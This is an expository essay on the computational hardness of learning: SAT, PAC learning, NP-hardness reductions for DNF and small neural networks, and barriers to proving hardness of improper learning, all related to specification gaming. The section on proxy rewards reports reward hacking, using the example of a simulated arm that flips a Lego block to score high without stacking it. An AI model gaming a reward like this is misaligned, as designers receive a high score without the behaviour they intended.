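# Computational hardness of learning and its bearing on specification gaming in AI

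## Worst-case hardness, learnability and specification gaming defined

Computational learning theory studies what machines can learn from examples and how much data and computing time they need. Several of its best-known results show that, under assumptions most computer scientists accept, some learning problems have no efficient algorithm. Specification gaming is a practical failure in which an AI system scores well on the objective its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted. The two are related because a system that cannot learn the intended task may still find another way to score well. How far the hardness results apply to such cases depends on exactly what they prove.

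### Satisfiability, P and NP

Most of these results go back to a single problem. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, starts from a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and asks whether some setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. Here is a small one, with three variables and three clauses:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

Every clause has to hold. Suppose x₁ is true. Then the second clause forces x₃ to be true, the third forces x₂ to be false, and the first holds already, so the formula is satisfiable. (One other setting out of the eight also works: x₁ false, x₂ true, x₃ false.)

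With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, about 10³⁰, and nobody knows a method that avoids an exponentially long search on every formula. Checking a proposed setting is easy because it takes only one pass through the clauses. The classes P and NP make this gap between finding and checking precise. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Such algorithms are called "efficient" in this field. NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the proof is the satisfying setting. Whether P equals NP is an open question, though most researchers expect it does not.

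Learning algorithms work from random examples and often make random choices themselves, so theorems about them usually involve one more class, RP, for randomised polynomial time. An RP algorithm never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and when the truth is "yes" it answers "yes" with probability at least one half. Twenty independent runs reduce the chance of missing a "yes" to less than one in a million. RP lies between P and NP. Hardness proofs for learning usually assume that RP and NP differ, which means that no RP algorithm solves SAT.

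A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another, such that an efficient solver for the second would also solve the first. For example, a simple reduction turns clauses of length four into clauses of length three. It replaces (a or b or c or d) with the pair (a or b or y) and (not y or c or d), where y is a new variable. If a or b is true, setting y to false makes both new clauses true. If c or d is true, setting y to true does the same. If all four are false, the first new clause is true only when y is true and the second only when y is false, so no value of y satisfies both. The pair can therefore be satisfied exactly when the original clause is true. Repeating this step shortens clauses of any length, so a fast solver for three-variable clauses would solve SAT in general.

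In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. A problem with this property is NP-hard, and an NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is NP-complete. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, one reduces SAT to it. Reducing the new problem to SAT shows only that it is no harder than SAT.

### Hard problems and easy instances

In the three-clause formula above, each decision forced the next. This happens whenever every clause has two variables, because if one literal is false, the other must be true. A computer can follow these chains of consequences quickly, so 2-SAT, the version with two variables per clause, is in P. With three variables per clause, a false literal leaves two others that could satisfy the clause, so the chains branch. This version, 3-SAT, is NP-complete.

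NP-completeness is a worst-case notion. If P and NP differ, every efficient algorithm fails on some 3-SAT formulas, but those formulas may be rare or artificial, and solvers have done much better in practice than the theory might suggest. At the SAT Competition, an annual contest for solver programs, the winner of the 2025 main track solved 327 of 400 benchmark formulas within 5,000 seconds each (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). The organisers had marked 62 of the 400 as having no known answer beforehand. According to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a conference report by the solver development group SAtRes, the 2026 winner solved 276 under the same time limit. The two counts do not show a trend, because the benchmark set changes every year and the 2026 rules allowed for 300 to 600 problems (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*).

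These formulas are also large. *GraphBench* (2025), a collection of test sets for machine learning, includes 31,024 formulas from the competition. The median formula has about 13,000 variables, and the largest has nearly 26 million. These sizes describe only the formulas people submit, some of which remain unsolved.

For random 3-SAT, where each clause is drawn at random, the ratio of clauses to variables largely predicts how hard a formula is to solve. When the ratio is low, nearly every formula has many solutions and a solver soon finds one. When it is high, the solver runs into contradictions early. The hardest formulas lie in between. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026), the solver's median number of branching decisions on 75-variable formulas rises with the ratio, peaks near 4.26 and then falls. Random formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable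 at about the same ratio. *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* (Lundow and Markström, 2017) puts the switch at no more than 4.262, based on simulations and an unproven monotonicity assumption.

Near that ratio, even small formulas can be too hard for good solvers. *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (Schwardt and Budich, 2025) describes a satisfiable formula with 1,000 variables that Kissat, a leading solver that can also prove formulas unsatisfiable, appears unable to solve. The paper's own random-search method solved it.

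Formulas from industry do not follow the same rule. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 766 circuits from a hardware-verification benchmark, wrote formulas for whether each circuit can go wrong at step K, for K up to 100, and timed a modern solver as the formulas grew. Solving time grew linearly for 333 circuits, polynomially for 268 and exponentially for 148, with 17 left unclassified. These labels come from curves fitted over a limited range, so they are not complexity results. The spread is still striking because the same tool wrote all the formulas and the ratio of clauses to variables was about the same in the easy and hard families. Shuffling the order of clauses and literals in the linear families, which barely changes the logical content, raised solving time by 738% on average.

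So how hard a given formula is depends partly on the solver. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) point out in *Hard Instances on Demand* that in theory no single formula is hard for every algorithm, because some algorithm has its answer stored. Their experiments also show that random sampling can greatly understate the worst case. They used an optimiser to search for 200-variable formulas that slow down three solvers at once, and the hardest it found was 26 times as hard as the hardest found by random sampling with an equal budget.

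### What it means to learn a function

The standard definition of learning from examples is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Fix a class of possible target functions, each assigning a label to every string of *n* bits. Someone picks a target *c* from the class and a probability distribution *D* over the inputs. The learner receives inputs drawn from *D*, each with its correct label, and outputs a predictor *h*. It is an efficient PAC learner for the class if, for every target, every distribution and every choice of ε and δ between 0 and 1,

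Pr[ error of *h* on new draws from *D* ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

and its running time is polynomial in *n*, 1/ε and 1/δ. The ε is the "approximately" and the δ is the "probably". The demanding part is "every distribution".

How many examples does this take? Suppose the class contains *N* functions and the learner outputs any member that fits all *m* examples. A function with error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all *m* with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Adding up over all *N* functions, the chance that some bad one survives is at most N·e^(−εm), and this falls below δ once

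m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. Enormous classes can therefore be cheap in data.

Parity functions illustrate this. A parity function has a hidden set of input positions, and its label is 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd and 0 otherwise. On 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ parity functions, and with ε and δ both at 1% the formula gives a sample size of about 7,400. Finding a function that fits those examples can still be impractical, at least for a learner that tries the candidates one at a time.

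A learner can fail at this task for lack of data, computing time, or a suitable model. With 50 examples, at least 2⁵⁰ parity functions fit all of them, so no amount of computing can pick out the right one. With 7,400, the examples contain enough information to identify it, but a search through 10³⁰ candidates would take too long to finish. If the model can only compare a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, neither more data nor more time will help, because no choice of weights can express parity, even for two bits. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, similarly divides the theory of deep learning into what networks can express, what training finds, and what carries over to new data. The hardness theorems discussed here concern computing time. They assume that the learner has enough examples and that it could in principle represent the target.

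For noise-free parity, though, exhaustive search is just a bad method. Write s₁ = 1 if position 1 belongs to the hidden set and s₁ = 0 if it does not, and likewise for the rest. Each example is then a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. On four bits, four examples might be:

| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
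| 1101 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₄ = 0 |

Adding the first equation to the last cancels s₁ and s₂, leaving s₄ = 1. The third equation then gives s₃ = 1, the second gives s₂ = 0 and the first gives s₁ = 1. The hidden set is therefore positions 1, 3 and 4, which determines the label of any new input. For example, 1111 has three ones in those positions, so its label is 1. This method is Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, and the number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of bits. For 100 bits and 7,400 examples, it takes fewer than a hundred million elementary steps.

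The method fails when a modest share of labels are wrong, because adding equations also adds up their errors. The belief that no efficient method recovers a parity from noisy random examples is an average-case assumption, since it concerns typical draws rather than the worst ones. Parity also shows that having solutions in separate clusters does not necessarily make a problem hard. As Lundow and Markström note, random systems of parity equations show this clustering, yet they are solvable in polynomial time. Researchers once suspected that the same clustering made random 3-SAT hard near the threshold.

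A proper learner must output a hypothesis of the same form as the target, while an improper learner may output any efficient predictor. Gaussian elimination is proper because it outputs a parity function. A neural network trained on the same examples would be an improper learner, because its predictions must be right but its weights need not identify a set of positions. A proof that proper learning is NP-hard may therefore reflect the difficulty of producing an answer in the required form, and prediction could still be easy.

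### Proxy rewards and gaming

In reinforcement learning there are no correct labels. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score computed in training is called the proxy reward, to distinguish it from what the designer wants. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is a reward signal, such behaviour is commonly called reward hacking.

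In one example of specification gaming, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one is fairly difficult, and the arm instead flipped the red block over so that its bottom face was on top. This earned a high proxy reward without stacking the blocks.

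Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, because the learning algorithm worked correctly as an optimiser. They also observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, though in the Lego case the loophole was easier than stacking the blocks. "Find behaviour that stacks the blocks" and "find behaviour that gets a high score" are separate computational problems, so a proof that the first is hard does not show how hard the second is.

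### What a hardness theorem asserts

In a typical hardness theorem for PAC learning, if RP and NP differ, then *for every* efficient learner *there is* a distribution, with a target from the class, on which the learner fails. This is much weaker than the claim that a single distribution and target defeat every efficient learner, because the bad distribution may depend on the learner, and a different learner may do well on it. The stronger claim cannot hold for a fixed target, since some learner has that target built in. For all efficient learners to fail on the same problem, the target must also be drawn at random.

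Anyone who wants to apply such a theorem to a real AI system therefore needs to establish three things. The first is whether the task is too hard for every efficient learner, including improper ones, or only for learners that must output a hypothesis in a particular form. The second is whether the distribution the developers train on is one of the hard ones. The third is whether, if the intended task is too hard to learn from that data, the same obstacle also prevents the system from learning to game the proxy reward or leaves gaming as the easiest way to score.

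## How a satisfiability problem is turned into a training problem

To prove that a learning problem is NP-hard, a theorist builds a dataset that encodes a hard puzzle. Every label is correct, and any hypothesis of the required form that fits the examples also contains a solution to the puzzle. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) contains one of the best-known datasets of this kind, and a small version fits in a table.

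### From a formula to a graph

The puzzle is graph 3-colouring. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some of them. The task is to give each vertex one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends.

Colouring is NP-hard because any 3-SAT formula can be rewritten as a graph. The graph starts with a triangle of vertices named True, False and Base, which must take three different colours. Each variable x has a vertex for x and a vertex for not-x, joined to each other and to Base. One of the two must then have True's colour and the other False's, so a colouring of the graph gives every variable a truth value.

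Each clause needs six more vertices. Three of them form a triangle p, q, r that acts as the OR of two vertices a and b, with an edge from a to p and another from b to q. If a and b both have False's colour, p and q take the other two colours and r must take False's colour. If a or b has True's colour, r can take that colour too. The other three vertices form a second triangle, which combines r with the clause's third literal in the same way. Edges from its last vertex to False and Base force that vertex to take True's colour. The graph therefore has a 3-colouring exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies every clause.

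The translation takes little computation. A formula with 100 variables and 426 clauses, near the ratio where random 3-SAT is hardest, becomes a graph with 2,759 vertices and 5,415 edges.

### From a graph to a training set

Pitt and Valiant's learner has to output a 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula, which is an OR of three ANDs. Each AND is called a term.

Suppose a graph has four vertices and the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4. Each training example has one input bit per vertex. Each vertex gives a positive example, with a zero at that vertex and ones elsewhere. Each edge gives a negative example, with zeros at the edge's two vertices and ones elsewhere.

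| Comes from | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | 0111 | 1 |
| Vertex 2 | 1011 | 1 |
| Vertex 3 | 1101 | 1 |
| Vertex 4 | 1110 | 1 |
| Edge 1–2 | 0011 | 0 |
| Edge 1–3 | 0101 | 0 |
| Edge 2–3 | 1001 | 0 |
| Edge 2–4 | 1010 | 0 |
| Edge 3–4 | 1100 | 0 |

This graph has a 3-colouring: vertices 1 and 4 are red, 2 is green and 3 is blue. To turn the colouring into a formula, write one term per colour, containing the variables of all the vertices that do *not* have that colour:

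(x₂ and x₃) or (x₁ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₁ and x₂ and x₄)

The positive example for vertex 4 is 1110. Its only zero is at x₄, which the red term leaves out, so the red term is true. Each of the other positive examples satisfies the term for its vertex's colour in the same way. A negative example such as 1100 has zeros at two vertices, in this case 3 and 4. Those vertices have different colours, so each of the three terms contains at least one of them, and all three terms are false. The same method turns any valid colouring of any graph into a formula that fits the examples.

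The reduction also needs the converse, that any 3-term DNF that fits the data gives a valid colouring. We colour each vertex according to a term that is true on its positive example. Suppose the two ends of an edge, say 2 and 4, got the same term. That term would be true on both 1011 and 1110. It could not contain x₂, which is 0 in the first string, or not-x₂, because x₂ is 1 in the second. For the same reason, it could not contain x₄ or not-x₄. The term would therefore ignore both positions and also be true on 1010, the negative example for edge 2–4. But then the formula would not fit the data, so the two ends must get different colours.

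Adding the missing edge 1–4 leaves the graph with no valid colouring and gives the training set one more negative example, 0110. Every pair of vertices now has an edge. With four positive examples and only three terms, two vertices joined by an edge must share a term, so no 3-term DNF fits the ten examples.

The argument above follows *Lecture 5* (Juba and Lu, 2015), a set of course notes that starts directly from graph colouring. Pitt and Valiant start from a more general problem, in which a constraint can cover more than two vertices and forbids giving all of them the same colour. This extends the result to formulas with only two terms, where ordinary graph colouring would not work because 2-colouring a graph is easy.

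### From fitting to learning

A PAC learner sees random examples and only has to be approximately right, so its formula may not fit a whole dataset. The reduction rules this out by giving each of the nine examples equal probability and setting the permitted error ε to 1/10. A formula that gets even one example wrong has an error of at least 1/9, so a formula within the limit must fit all nine.

Suppose an efficient proper learner for 3-term DNF exists. We run it on draws from this distribution and answer "yes" if it outputs a formula that fits all nine examples within its time limit, and "no" otherwise. If the graph has a 3-colouring, a target formula exists, so with probability at least 1 − δ the learner outputs a formula that fits, and this formula gives us a colouring. If the graph has no 3-colouring, the PAC guarantee does not apply, because no function in the class produces the labels,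 but for the same reason no formula the learner outputs can fit all nine examples. The procedure therefore never answers "yes" wrongly, and with δ at one half it finds a colouring at least half the time when there is one. This makes it an RP algorithm for 3-colouring, and also for SAT, which reduces to 3-colouring. So unless RP equals NP, no efficient proper learner for 3-term DNF exists.

The same construction works for any number of vertices. The 2,759-vertex graph gives 8,174 examples, and ε only has to be slightly smaller than 1/8,174, so the learner's running time stays polynomial.

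Pitt and Valiant prove that for any k of at least 4, learning k-term DNF stays hard even if the learner may use up to 2k − 3 terms (17 terms for a 10-term target). But if the learner may use as many terms as there are positive examples, fitting their dataset is trivial, because each term can cover one example.

The distribution is also unusual, because it puts all its weight on strings that encode a graph. Pitt and Valiant acknowledge that their proofs show learning to be infeasible only for particular distributions. If the graph is easy to colour, a 3-term DNF for its training set is also easy to find.

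### The same functions in another form

In the table, every positive example has one zero and every negative example has two, so the rule "at most one zero" labels all nine correctly. The same rule would correctly label the examples built from any graph, whether or not the graph has a 3-colouring, and finding the rule doesn't require colouring the graph.

This rule requires at least one of the two bits to be 1 for every pair of positions, so it is an AND of ORs. Formulas of this form, like the SAT formula at the start of the previous section, are in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A 3-CNF has at most three literals in each clause.

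The escape works for every 3-term DNF target and every distribution, because each 3-term DNF is equivalent to a 3-CNF. To convert one, form every clause that takes one literal from each of the three terms. If some term is true, all its literals are true, so every clause contains a true literal. If all three terms are false, each has a false literal, and the clause made from those three is false. For the formula found above this gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 clauses, which simplify to five:

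(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₄) and (x₃ or x₄)

There is one clause for each edge of the graph, so anyone could have written this formula down without knowing the colouring.

A simple algorithm can learn a 3-CNF. It starts with the AND of every possible clause of up to three literals, of which there are at most about (2n)³ on n variables. It then deletes every clause that is false on any positive example. No clause of the target is false on a positive example, so the algorithm deletes none of them. Because the remaining formula contains all of the target's clauses, it rejects every negative example. It also accepts every positive example in the training set, since any clause that was false on one has been deleted. On the four-vertex data, the algorithm ends with a formula equivalent to "at most one zero".

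Outputting a 3-CNF instead requires more data. With 100 variables and both ε and δ at 1%, the sample-size formula from the previous section gives about 33,000 examples for a learner that outputs a fitting 3-term DNF. A 3-CNF can use any of about 1.3 million clauses of up to three literals, so the same formula gives about 91 million examples for a learner that outputs a fitting 3-CNF. Zhao describes this as turning a computational barrier into a greater need for data. The number of examples is still polynomial, so the 3-CNF learner counts as efficient.

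It is NP-hard to learn 3-term DNF as 3-term DNF, but easy to learn it as 3-CNF. The two results are compatible because sorting the positive examples into three groups, one per term, amounts to colouring the graph, whereas predicting labels requires no grouping. If a designer wanted a colouring but used label accuracy as a proxy reward, the rule "at most one zero" would get a perfect score without containing a colouring.

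### A network with three nodes

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) applies the same idea to a neural network with n binary inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. The training problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds fit all of a given set of labelled examples.

Their source problem is set splitting, which László Lovász had proved NP-complete. Given a set of elements and a list of subsets, the task is to divide the elements into two groups so that no listed subset lies entirely within one group. This is the two-colour version of the problem Pitt and Valiant used. (A recent survey, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, gives the source problem as 3-dimensional matching, which is a mistake.)

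The training set contains the all-zeros string as a positive example. For each element, it also has a negative example with a single 1 at that element's position, and for each subset, a positive example with 1s at its members' positions. In Blum and Rivest's example, which has three elements and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the positive examples are 000, 110 and 011, and the negative ones are 100, 010 and 001.

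In the first case, the output node computes AND, so both hidden nodes must accept every positive example. Putting 1 and 3 in one group and 2 in the other splits both subsets. The first hidden node has weights −1, 3, −1 and accepts sums above −½, so it rejects 100 and 001 and accepts the other four examples. The second node, with weights 3, −1, 3 and the same threshold, rejects only 010. Together they fit all six examples.

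In the other direction, each hidden node in a network that fits the examples must accept 000, so its threshold is below zero. If one node rejected every member of a listed subset individually, the weight for each member would be at or below that threshold. Because the threshold is negative, the sum of those weights would also be at or below it, and the node would reject the subset's own example, which is positive. So no node rejects all the members of a listed subset, and grouping the elements by which node rejects them solves the splitting problem. Blum and Rivest add three more inputs and six more examples that the network can fit only if its output node acts as an AND.

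The architecture is tiny and fixed, and only the number of inputs grows. In *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions* (1995), DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag extended the result to a three-node network with a continuous activation function. They noted that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of inputs is constant. Allowing some errors does not remove the difficulty in general. Stephen Judd had already shown that getting even two-thirds of the examples right is NP-hard for larger and less regular networks.

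A change of representation makes Blum and Rivest's data easy too. Give a single threshold node the original inputs plus the product of every pair of inputs, and let it compute

1 − (number of ones) + 2 × (number of pairs of ones).

The result is 1 for the all-zeros string, 0 for a string with a single 1, and at least 1 for a string with two or more. A threshold of ½ therefore fits the examples for every element and every subset of two or more, whether or not a split exists. Suitable weights on the three extra inputs and their products fit the six added examples as well. Blum and Rivest prove a similar result for a variant of their network whose output node computes XOR, which fires when exactly one hidden node does. A single node with pairwise products can fit any data this variant can fit, and linear programming finds the weights in polynomial time. They conclude that the choice of network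 and input encoding matters a great deal.

### Exact training of ReLU networks

Modern networks use continuous activations such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z). The natural complexity class for training them is the existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ. It contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. SAT is one of them, because the equation x(1 − x) = 0 restricts x to 0 or 1, and a clause such as (x₁ or not x₂) becomes x₁ + (1 − x₂) ≥ 1. ∃ℝ therefore contains all of NP, and most researchers expect it to be strictly larger.

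*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proves that deciding whether any weights bring the training error below a given threshold is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class ∃ℝ. The proof relies on an unusual pattern of connections, chosen to be hard to train. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to ordinary fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, two inputs and two outputs, even when the data has only 13 distinct labels.

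Along any line through the input space, each hidden ReLU adds at most one bend to the function the network computes, so four of them give at most five straight pieces. Bertschinger and colleagues place data points so that four bends can fit them in essentially one way, except that the slope of one piece can vary. That slope represents an unknown real number X. With two inputs, each such pattern becomes a stripe across the plane, and a data point where stripes cross can force a relation such as X + Y = Z. The second output shares its bends with the first, which makes it possible to force X · Y = 1. Deciding whether a list of such equations has a real solution is already ∃ℝ-complete. With only one output, the training problem is NP-complete.

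Some of these datasets have only irrational solutions, so no computer could store the exact weights. In *Why ReLU?* (2026), Doron-Arad and Mossel limited each weight to a polynomial number of bits and found that training deep ReLU networks is then NP-complete. Finite precision therefore moves the problem from ∃ℝ to NP but leaves it NP-hard. According to *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026), Goel, Klivans, Manurangsi and Reichman proved in 2021 that finding the best-fitting weights is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with no hidden neurons.

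Engineers routinely train networks with millions of neurons despite these results. One reason is that they rarely need the exact optimum, and Abrahamsen and colleagues did not know whether their problem stays hard if the error only has to be close to the minimum. The other reason is the width of the networks. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that a network with more hidden neurons than data points can always fit the data exactly, provided no input appears with two different labels.

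One way to do this is to choose a direction along which all the inputs have different positions, as they do along almost any direction, and sort the points by position. Each point gets its own ReLU, which is zero at all earlier points and positive from that point onwards. A single pass through the sorted points then sets the output weights. Each new weight corrects the error at its own point without changing the output at earlier points.

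For example, suppose the positions are 0, 1 and 2 and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. Use ReLU(z + 1), ReLU(z) and ReLU(z − 1). At position 0 only the first is active, with value 1, so its weight is 1. At position 1 the first contributes 2, so the second needs a weight of −2 to bring the total to 0. At position 2 the first two give 3 − 4 = −1, so the third needs a weight of 2. The resulting network fits all three points:

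ReLU(z + 1) − 2·ReLU(z) + 2·ReLU(z − 1)

In a network with several outputs, each output has its own set of weights on the same hidden neurons. The hard datasets are no longer hard to fit in this setting, because their hardness depends on the network having too few bends. When the network has a spare bend for every point, it can fit the points without satisfying the equations they encode.

Overparameterisation, the use of far more weights than a fit needs, thus avoids the hardness of fitting, much as using 3-CNF hypotheses avoids the hardness of learning 3-term DNF. Shrinking the network again can be hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the minimum number of neurons is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even when the input is one-dimensional.

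Fitting also achieves less than learning. The left-to-right construction fits random labels as easily as meaningful ones, so a perfect fit obtained this way is no evidence of good predictions on new data. Unlike the 3-CNF learner, the construction comes with no bound on the number of examples it needs. Whether gradient descent finds wide fits that also predict well depends on the task, and parity is a standard case where it struggles. Bertschinger and colleagues also distinguish fitting from learning, saying they know of no direct consequence of their hardness theorem for the complexity of PAC learning.

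### What the theorems rule out

If RP and NP differ, no efficient method can take an arbitrary dataset and reliably find a 3-term DNF, or weights for a three-node network, whenever a perfect fit of that form exists. This result assumes that the method must work on every dataset and that the form is small and fixed in advance. None of these three conditions applies to a developer who trains a wide network on data that nobody built from a graph. Showing that learning is hard when the learner can choose any output form requires other proofs. Hirahara (2022) observes in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that NP-hardness gets harder to prove as the range of permitted hypotheses grows.

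## Why NP-hardness says less about learners free to use any predictor

The reductions in the previous section need not apply to an improper learner, because it does not have to output a 3-term DNF or any other fixed form. A developer who trains a large neural network and checks only whether its predictions are right is, in effect, doing improper learning.

### What the reductions lose

Those training sets are small enough to memorise. About 111,000 random draws will include all 8,174 examples from the 2,759-vertex graph with 99% probability, and a table of the examples with their labels is an efficient predictor. The learner can build this table without colouring the graph, so it can succeed whether or not the required colouring exists.

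A reduction from SAT to improper learning would need much more elaborate data. Some small circuit must predict the labels if the formula is satisfiable, and every small circuit must fail if it is not. The examples must also be spread over far more inputs than a lookup table can hold.

Relaxing the required form even slightly can remove the hardness. Pitt and Valiant proved that it is NP-hard to learn threshold functions with weights of 0 or 1 if the learner's weights must also be 0 or 1. If the learner may use any weights, linear programming solves the problem.

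But a problem may still be hard for improper learners even when an NP-hardness proof doesn't apply to them. The 3-CNF method extends to DNF formulas with k terms by using clauses of up to k literals, and its running time grows as the number of variables raised to a power proportional to k. For a 10-term formula on 100 variables, there are more than 10¹⁶ such clauses. According to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), nobody has found a faster method for constant k in the four decades since Valiant described this one.

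### The barrier of Applebaum, Barak and Xiao

Most researchers believe that improper learning is hard in general, meaning that no efficient PAC learner exists for the class of all functions with small circuits. They would like to derive this from the assumption that P and NP differ. In 2008, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao proved in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* that the standard kinds of reduction cannot do this unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

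The polynomial hierarchy extends NP. A problem is in NP if the answer is yes exactly when *there is* a short string that passes an efficient check. Problems at the second level can add a "for all". For example, a circuit can be replaced by one with at most 100 gates if *there is* a circuit of that size that agrees with the original *for all* inputs. The third level allows another "there is", and so on. Most complexity theorists expect each level to contain problems that the level below does not. A collapse to the second level would mean that every problem in the hierarchy could be expressed with one "there is" and one "for all". This would be nearly as surprising as P equaling NP, though it would not imply it.

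The proof starts from the program that generates the examples. A reduction turns a formula into this program, called a sampler, which takes random bits and prints an example with its label. For the four-vertex graph of the previous section, the sampler picks a vertex or an edge at random and prints its string and label. To predict the label of 1010, we look for a random choice that makes the sampler print 1010. That choice is edge 2–4, and the sampler prints it with the label 0, so we predict 0. If a sampler's labels depend only on the inputs, anyone who can find random bits that produce a given input can predict its label without a learner.

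Now suppose that some reduction from SAT to improper learning works. If an efficient algorithm could run all its samplers backwards, that algorithm could take the learner's place and solve SAT. So if SAT is hard, some of the samplers must be hard to run backwards. Functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs are called one-way functions, and cryptography depends on them. Nobody knows how to build one from the assumption that P and NP differ. (The samplers give only a weaker version, because the formulas whose samplers are hard to invert may depend on the inverting algorithm.)

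The last step uses a 2006 result of Akavia, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Moshkovitz. If an algorithm could solve SAT by sending an inverter a single batch of questions, a powerful but untrusted prover could answer the questions instead and, in a short exchange, convince a checker that a formula is *unsatisfiable*. Any satisfying setting is already a short proof that a formula is satisfiable. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos showed in the 1980s that if unsatisfiable formulas had short interactive proofs as well, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

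What Applebaum and colleagues could prove depends on how a reduction uses the learner:

| Reduction from SAT | Consequence if it works |
|---|---|
| Builds one sampler and asks only whether its labels are learnable | The hierarchy collapses |
| Asks the learner for many predictors at once, then runs them on inputs chosen in advance | The hierarchy collapses |
| Asks in a fixed number of rounds and may inspect the predictors' code | Any NP problem that is hard on average yields a one-way function |
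| Asks in a number of rounds that grows with the formula | None known |

The first row covers every earlier NP-hardness proof for learning that they knew of. The consequence in the third row is not implausible, but proving it would be a major breakthrough in cryptography. All three consequences still follow if the labels are noisy and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best small circuit.

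Similar barriers exist outside learning theory. Under standard assumptions, reductions that fix all their questions in advance cannot show that an NP problem that is hard in the worst case must also be hard on average. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* describes these results, which are by Feigenbaum and Fortnow and by Bogdanov and Trevisan. The same difficulty arises in improper learning because the predictor only has to be right on most examples.

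The barrier limits methods of proof, but it is not evidence that improper learning is easy. If one-way functions exist, improper learning is hard, whether or not anyone can derive that from P ≠ NP.

### Hirahara's theorem on short programs

Hirahara got closer to improper learning by limiting the length of the predictor and leaving its form free. The input to the problem is a number s and a sampler for n-bit examples with labels. Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard, under randomised reductions, to distinguish two cases:

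- Some efficient program of size s predicts every label correctly.
- No program of size up to s·n^ε is right with probability above ½ + 2^(−n^(1−δ)), even if it may run for any length of time.

Here δ can be any positive constant, and ε shrinks slowly towards zero as n grows. The first case is perfect prediction and the second is almost exactly chance.

A small version of the construction shows where the hardness comes from. Three people, A, B and C, each have a random key of 1,000 bits. To make an example, we pick the label at random and split it into two random bits u and v that add up to it, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. We then mask u once with A's key and once with B's, and mask v once with B's key and once with C's. Masking a bit means drawing 1,000 fresh random bits, adding up those at the positions where the key has a 1, and adding the total to the bit. The example consists of all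 the fresh random bits and the four masked bits, 4,004 bits in total.

Anyone who holds B's key can recover both u and v and add them to get the label. A and C can also do this together, but A alone can recover only u, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the label is. Because the keys are random, a program needs about 1,000 bits to store one. The shortest program that predicts the labels therefore contains B's key and is about 1,000 bits long, and a much shorter program can do little better than guess.

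With three people, B is obviously enough. When there are many people and a complicated rule determines which groups can recover the label, finding the smallest sufficient group, or even one close to the smallest, is NP-hard. A program that predicts the labels and is not much longer than necessary would have to contain the keys of such a group.

But predicting the labels is easy. Unmasking only adds bits together, so the label is a parity of the example's 4,004 bits, and Hirahara remarks that Gaussian elimination easily finds a hypothesis consistent with the data. By the sample-size formula given earlier, about 278,000 examples are enough for a parity that fits them all to have an error of at most 1% with 99% probability. Elimination might return the parity that unmasks u with A's key and v with C's. That parity predicts every label, but it takes about 2,000 bits to write down when 1,000 would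 be enough. The NP-hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program exists, which a learner that only has to predict never needs to do. Some researchers have since used this theorem in a disputed argument that training on data cannot produce human-like AI.

An improper learner may output a predictor that is longer than the target by any polynomial factor, but Hirahara's factor n^ε is smaller than any fixed power of n. According to Hirahara, raising the factor to 1.01n would solve a famous open problem by proving that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average.

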